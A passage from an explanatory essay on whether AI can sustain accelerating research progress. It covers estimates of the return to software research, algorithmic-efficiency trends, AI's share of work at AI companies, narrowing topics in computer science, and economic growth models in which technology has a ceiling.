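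Some of the work has moved from finding proofs to understanding them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts have not yet fully understood even the five solutions Astra found. The tests also don't measure how well AI chooses what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. AI may be starting to choose questions too, since some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

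Success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will succeed in fields that depend on experiments. Everything Astra needed for the Erdős problems was on a sealed computer, which could also check its answers. Each failure cost a few hundred dollars or somewhat more. If a system proposed 172 ineffective drugs, only laboratory work and trials in patients could show that they were ineffective.

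## Research on AI itself

Unlike mathematics, research on AI depends on experiments, but most of them run on computers, so an AI system can carry them out without a laboratory or patients. Companies that develop AI already use their systems to write code and test changes to the next ones. As AI takes on more of this work, each improvement could speed up the next, unless the difficulty of new discoveries grows faster than the systems improve.

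### The return to research on software

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. If a better method halves the computing power needed, efficiency doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a system to match it by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

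The return to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Jones's equation, r is 1/β if nobody duplicates work. With duplication and steadily growing effort, this becomes

r = λ/β

Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for the American economy, so cumulative research has to double about four times for TFP to double once.

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. If r is 1.25, that factor is only 1.74, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.83, the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, the factor is 2.3, so progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time. In general, progress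 accelerates only if r is above 1, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

The equation also gives the speed of the change. Replacing research effort with chips times A yields

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| Case | λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
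|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.06 times |
| Default values in *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.95 times |
| Invented case without duplication | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 times |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work on software. The last two cases have the same r, but progress accelerates much faster in the invented one. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 8 years in the invented case and 19 years with *GATE*'s values. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise between a millionfold and 10^16-fold before reaching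 effective limits.

Models of the whole economy tend to predict less dramatic effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) uses American data to simulate three ways AI might help people find ideas, and concludes that AI alone may not be enough to speed up discovery indefinitely. This is unsurprising if r for the whole economy is near 0.25, but r may be different for software.

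### Estimating r from scarce data

The Stockfish estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1 even there. Most software has no comparable record, only an average rate of progress over many years. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period |
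|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 2 years | 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 |

They began with a wide range of possible values for λ and β, then used each field's growth rates to narrow it. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. Because they had only one growth rate for each field, they also could not check whether Jones's equation fits.

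Some of the growth rates are rough. The figure for SAT solvers comes from a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning describe how much computing and practice a system needs in training. Neither directly measures how many AI researchers a given set of chips could run. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate, which is the only one below 1.

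### Researchers and computing power grew together

A more serious problem is that the estimates for these four fields count people but not the computing power they used. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas. Without better hardware, software might have advanced much more slowly.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, the number of researchers doubles every two years, and the computing power for experiments quadruples every year. If research effort includes only researchers, r is 2. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort doubles 1.5 times a year and r is 0.67. If AI then replaces the researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, only a third of the effort grows with the software,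 so the effective return is 0.22, far too low for progress to accelerate.

The two-thirds share is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training leading models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending should roughly match its contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

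Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Their usefulness would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. If better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, a fixed number of chips can run more of them, and the effective return is higher than in the example. If every idea needs a large test and the tests keep needing as much computing power, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, tried to measure how easily thinking and experiments can replace each other and got inconclusive results.

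### How fast algorithms are improving

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lower estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For this stage, Anson Ho and co-authors (2024) estimate threefold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole process, including the later training that makes a model useful, Whitfill and co-authors (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) tenfold.

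Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress much as economists calculate TFP, by subtracting the contribution of computing power from the total improvement. Any error in the computing figures therefore becomes an error in the estimate. Those figures have been uncertain since 2024, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

The difference between small and large models also suggests that some algorithmic improvements help only when there is enough computing power to use them. If so, software progress would eventually stall with a fixed number of chips, however many AI researchers worked on it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may instead have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more chips, and might find other methods if the supply stopped growing.

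### How much of the work AI does

Most figures on AI's share of the work come from the companies that develop it. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, its engineers reported about a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's comparison of decisions about AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

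These figures probably overstate AI's effect on discovery. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and more code can mean longer programs instead of better ones. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research group that tests AI systems and where Cunningham works, technical workers reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down, though it used older systems.

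In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds AI useful for research, but the increase measures effort rather than discoveries. In companies' published evaluations of the work itself, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

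### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these estimates to ask whether AI progress could now accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests of AI's abilities into one score. They put the return to research at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort, counting people and computing power together, both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

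With a return of 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in programming. At that time, Anthropic's best model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency would bring only about 1.5 times as much research effort. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

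They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the work people do. If that work is a third of research effort, a fourfold gain raises the total 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point. The recent gain could also be much larger than the average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

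The threshold depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The table shows their calculation repeated for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
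| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough to reach the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached it therefore depends on the lower estimates of algorithmic progress being right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a further complication, the delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. If the delay is long, progress could take time to speed up even after the feedback becomes strong enough.

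### Narrowing attention in computer science

Research could also slow because too many people pursue the same ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It changed little for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

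Over the same years, AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues define AI broadly, including image processing and even QR codes. They also recorded 918,862 changes in researchers' main subject between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of these were moves into AI. At most 46% were moves out, so AI gained researchers from the other two on balance, but this doesn't mean that most computer scientists switched.

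The claim about exhaustion is based on counting nouns in papers. Lu and colleagues treat a noun as an established idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The number of active nouns rose after two breakthroughs, the AlexNet image-recognition system of 2012 and the Transformer, but each time it later fell below the curve they had fitted to it. The shortfall was larger after the Transformer. They report a similar cycle in structural biology.

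This is weak evidence that ideas are running out. The newsletter article *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that a fashionable word can spread without any discovery behind it. The fitted curve also has six unknowns, while the AlexNet period (2012 to 2017) has only six yearly counts, so the curve could fit well even if the cycle were not real.

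The latest downturn is even more doubtful. A noun counts as established in 2024 only if it appears in ten papers in 2025, and the data come from a December 2025 copy of the database, which probably lacked some of that year's papers. Lu and colleagues also say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

Even if the pattern is real, it is not evidence of a technical ceiling for AI. Lu and colleagues call the upper limit of their curve the "carrying capacity", a term from ecology, but it limits the number of nouns in use, not what AI systems can do. It also rises with each breakthrough, which a limit set by a fixed stock of discoveries would not do. They attribute the pattern to successful methods drawing people away from the varied work that might produce the next ones. Good ideas would then remain unexplored, much as strong moves did in professional Go before AlphaGo.

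### If productivity keeps falling when machines do the research

By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity is probably falling faster in AI than in any case they studied. If effort triples every year while efficiency grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, compared with 6.8% a year for computer chips. But the implied β is only about 1, because efficiency also triples every year. As with chips, productivity has fallen quickly mainly because companies have expanded research so fast.

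Longer education can't explain such a fast decline, since people who joined the field in 2025 did not need three times as much training as those who joined in 2024. Crowding is a more likely cause. With a λ of 0.4, the same growth rates would give a β of 0.4, and each doubling of efficiency would reduce research productivity by a quarter instead of a half.

AI research will become a more informative case as AI does more of it. If research productivity keeps falling, the time people need to learn the field was not the whole cause. Ideas might be running out, but the supply of chips might also be limiting experiments, or copies of the same system might be duplicating each other's work.

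Progress could also stall if AI improves only some of the steps. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that step became free, efficiency would only double. Some steps also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues cite a basic computing routine that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so it can improve at most twofold. Reaching such a limit would be weak evidence of how much better AI software as a whole could become.

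As in mathematics, a fairer test would give each new AI system the same problem and the same resources, in this case a fixed number of chips. Evidence of exhaustion would be stronger if several generations of systems, built in different ways, all slowed at about the same level of efficiency. Companies could also help by publishing what they spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending.

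## Economic growth if technology has a maximum

Suppose research eventually finds every idea that could raise TFP, so that technology reaches its ceiling. Incomes would keep rising for a while, and output could keep growing for a long time, depending mainly on whether production still needs people.

### If production still needs people

In the standard growth model, output depends on technology, machines and labour, and the owners of machines earn about a third of income. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, but machines wear out at the same rate however many there are. Once TFP stops rising, more and more of a country's saving goes into replacing old machines, until nothing is left over for new ones. Output per worker then settles at a constant level:

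output per worker = A^(3/2) × (share of income saved ÷ share of machines that wear out each year)^(1/2)

The exponent on A is above 1 because better technology also raises the income that pays for machines. If the ceiling on TFP is five times today's level, output per worker eventually reaches about 11 times today's. Doubling the share of income saved would raise that long-run level by another 41%, but only once. If 5% of machines wear out each year, the gap between actual and long-run output per worker halves about every 21 years, so incomes would keep rising for decades after the last discovery. Income per person would eventually stop growing, though total output could still grow with the population.

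Ideas would also contribute less and less before that point, since in the bounded idea production function growth shrinks along with the remaining gap.

A single ceiling on TFP is a simplification, because different tasks have different limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model output as produced by tasks that can't easily replace one another. They note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have little room to improve because Carnot's theorem limits their efficiency. Spending shifts away from tasks that become cheap, so output comes to depend on those that are essential and hard to improve.

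As an invented example of this effect, suppose all tasks take equal shares of spending, and a 10% fall in the price of one task leads people to use only about 5% more of it relative to the others. If AI made half of the tasks free, and all the workers and machines moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold and then stop growing. Aghion and colleagues suggest representing a firm physical limit by putting a maximum on productivity in physical tasks. With such a maximum, even an AI far more intelligent than people might bring a large one-off gain but not continuing growth.

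Technology can also improve by letting machines take over more tasks, even if the machines themselves get no better. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and there is no other technical progress. Output eventually grows by about 2% a year, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income although their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. If some tasks always need a person, this kind of progress also has a ceiling, and growth ends once machines do all the other tasks.

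### If machines can do everything

Once machines can do every task, including building more machines, no shortage of workers makes an extra machine less useful than the last. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the yearly output of each unit of them. The economy grows at this rate:

growth rate = share of income saved × A − share of machines that wear out each year

Suppose that in a fully automated economy, people save 20% of income, 5% of machines wear out each year, and a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. The economy grows by 5% a year. If technology becomes three times as good and then hits its ceiling, growth settles at 25% a year. If technology kept improving instead, growth would keep speeding up. A ceiling on technology therefore limits the growth rate in a fully automated economy, whereas it limits the level of income in one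 that needs workers.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion, that fully automating production would greatly raise growth on its own, while automating research might not.

Growth of this kind lasts only until energy, land or materials run short. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. At 25% a year, the same increase would take about 140 years. An economy confined to the Earth would run short much sooner, because the planet intercepts only a tiny fraction of the sun's light. Better efficiency would delay the shortage only a little. If the world's devices work at 11% of their theoretical limit, perfect ones would deliver about nine times as much from the same energy, and an economy growing by 25% a year would use up that gain in ten years.

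It is unclear how soon such limits would constrain growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against a huge acceleration in growth and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive. It finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but warns against high confidence and lists physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.

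### Software that speeds up and then slows down

Progress can accelerate toward a ceiling before it slows. Forethought forecasts this pattern for AI software if AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Progress would slow once the remaining improvements became so small that the growing research workforce could no longer compensate.

The bounded equation gives the point at which growth starts to slow. If research effort is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β) × (1 − A/M), where M is the ceiling. The table uses two sets of values from the discussion of AI research, both with a return to research of 1.25.

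| Values | Share of the ceiling at which growth is fastest | Fastest growth if the ceiling is a millionfold improvement | If it is a 10^16-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1, β = 0.8) | 17% | 9 times the starting rate | 920 times |
| *GATE* defaults (λ = 0.40, β = 0.32) | 7% | 2.3 times | 14 times |

Forethought assumed that software could improve by between a millionfold and 10^16-fold before reaching its limit. The speed of an acceleration depends heavily on this number, which nobody can measure. Tom Davidson of Forethought said in an online discussion that he had interviewed people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, then asked others to review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in his simulations.

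### Growth can stop without a ceiling

Technology can also level off while plenty of discoveries remain, simply because fewer and fewer people are looking for them. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, applies his idea production function to a shrinking population. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all the research that anyone will ever do amounts to only a hundred years' work at today's rate. A finite amount of research produces a finite amount of progress:

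final A ÷ today's A = (1 + β × today's growth rate of A ÷ rate of population decline)^(1/β)

With a β of 3, growth of 1% a year and a population shrinking by 1% a year, technology stops improving at 1.6 times its present level. Jones puts the long-run gain in income at 60–90%, depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Even in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find, income stops growing at 2.7 times its present level. Jones reports that technology would get halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years, which matches his formula for a population falling by 0.5% a year. If it falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

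On a graph, this plateau would look just like a ceiling. The difference would show up in research productivity, which falls about fourfold and then stays constant in Jones's case but falls to zero at a ceiling. Another difference is that a new supply of researchers, human or not, would restart growth in Jones's case.

Populations may well shrink. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two children per woman, and Jones cites United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

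With a constant population, living standards instead rise without limit, but ever more slowly. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year, and at that pace all past research adds up to only about 23 years' work at today's level. If effort now stayed constant for 10,000 years, cumulative research would rise about 430-fold. With a β of 3.1, that would make technology only seven times better.

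Growth could slow long before the population shrinks. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) breaks down the sources of growth in American income per person, which has risen 2% a year since the 1950s.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More investment in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
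| More of the population in work | 0.2 |

Population growth is the only source of economic growth that can continue indefinitely, which would leave growth at about 0.3% a year. Jones lists some forces that could delay this slowdown, including the entry of Chinese and Indian researchers and the use of AI.

Growth could also stop because companies lose the incentive to innovate. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation replaces the previous one and takes two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. If AI makes the first step almost instant, a new product soon loses its market to the next one. Companies then earn too little to pay for the human step, and growth tapers off even though good ideas remain.

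### A thousand times as much research

How much a ceiling matters also depends on β. If research effort kept growing by 4.3% a year, cumulative research would take about 160 years to rise a thousandfold from today's level. A research force a thousand times today's size would do so in about 23 years, but people alone couldn't supply one. Karnofsky's *One Cold Link* quotes Charles Jones's estimate that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers, so even if everyone did research, the number would rise only about 700-fold.

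Without a ceiling, A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research. If cumulative research grows a thousandfold, technology improves about ninefold with a β of 3.1 (1,000^(1/3.1)) and a thousandfold with a β of 1. The table shows the results with ceilings, calculated from the bounded equation and assuming that technology started near zero.

| Ceiling | Technology after 1,000 times the research, β = 3.1 | β = 1 |
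|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 times today's level | 1,000 times |
| 100 times today's level | 9.1 times | 100 times |
| 5 times today's level | 4.9 times | 5.0 times |

A ceiling at 100 times today's level barely changes the result for a β of 3.1, because research gets so hard that technology never comes near the limit. The same ceiling cuts the result for a β of 1 by a factor of ten. A ceiling at five times today's level changes both results and makes them almost equal. In that case, β would affect how soon technology reached the limit but would have little effect on how far it got.

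### Applying the human β to machines

The ninefold figure depends on using a β of 3.1 for whoever does the additional research. That value comes from human researchers, so it may reflect their limits as well as any real shortage of easy discoveries. Using it for AI researchers assumes that research productivity fell entirely because discoveries became harder to find. Using a β of 1 assumes that about two-thirds of the fall came from the limits of human researchers. Either forecast is built on an assumption about how hard the remaining discoveries are, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

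As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI might solve a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

Estimates for human researchers also differ. Almeida and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Klüppel and Knott, which measured research productivity differently, found a φ between 1.02 and 1.24. This would make β slightly negative, meaning that existing knowledge makes further progress easier. Klüppel and Knott attribute the fall in total research productivity to how companies and universities organise research. If their φ also held for AI, a thousandfold increase in research would improve technology by much more than a thousandfold, unless a ceiling stopped it.

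The choice of β also determines what automating research can do for long-run growth. In a model that Jones sets out in his lecture slides, people still produce the goods while machines do a growing share of research:

long-run growth rate of A = population growth rate ÷ (β − share of research tasks that machines do)

With a β of 3.1 and a population growing by 1% a year, complete automation of research would raise growth only from 0.32% to 0.48% a year. With a β of 1, growth would become explosive as the automated share approached 100%. Jones adds that researchers might instead quickly discover all possible ideas, in which case the ceiling would end the acceleration.

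Another of Jones's slides shows several possible futures for the idea production function, all with the same past. Ideas could run out, arrive in waves with each major new technology, or become easier to find as knowledge grows. A β estimated from past data can't show which will happen.

### How long present growth can last

Some writers have argued for a limit without using any estimate of β. In *Limits to growth* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that present growth rates can't last. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his argument, which starts from a world economy that doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand years at that pace would multiply output by 10^200, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms.

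Karnofsky uses a more cautious growth rate of 2% a year, which would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so people would have to support several of today's world economies on every atom in the galaxy.

One objection to a limit based on matter is that a better song or medicine can be worth more than an old one without using more atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds by setting an extremely generous limit. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world's yearly output, that a person could live a year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living such a year. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in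 a year, but this adds only about a century to his figure.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

The answer is persuasive because, with exponential growth, the exact limit has little effect on when growth would reach it. At 2% a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays that date by only 116 years. But Karnofsky says he never meant it as a mathematical proof. In a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one reader points out that people may find several economies per atom unrealistic, but that doesn't show that physics sets a lower limit. Hanson also restricts the claim to gains in value for minds like ours, in a passage from his book *The Age of Em* quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*.

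The argument applies to a constant growth rate, so it doesn't prove that technology has a ceiling. With a constant number of researchers and a β of 3.1, growth would fall far below 2% a year, but technology could keep improving slowly without ever reaching a ceiling.

Counting atoms also gives little indication of how near a limit is. It rules out neither a ceiling of five times present output, which growth of 2% a year would reach in about 80 years, nor one of 10^70 times present output, which would take about 8,100 years. Karnofsky thinks growth could stagnate, explode or collapse. Output would reach the atom limit in about 250 years if it doubled every year, and in about 20 if it doubled every month. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers a common reaction to his argument, "Call me in a few thousand years", by saying that a few thousand years is short compared with the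 age of the universe. That is true, but it doesn't bring the limit any closer.
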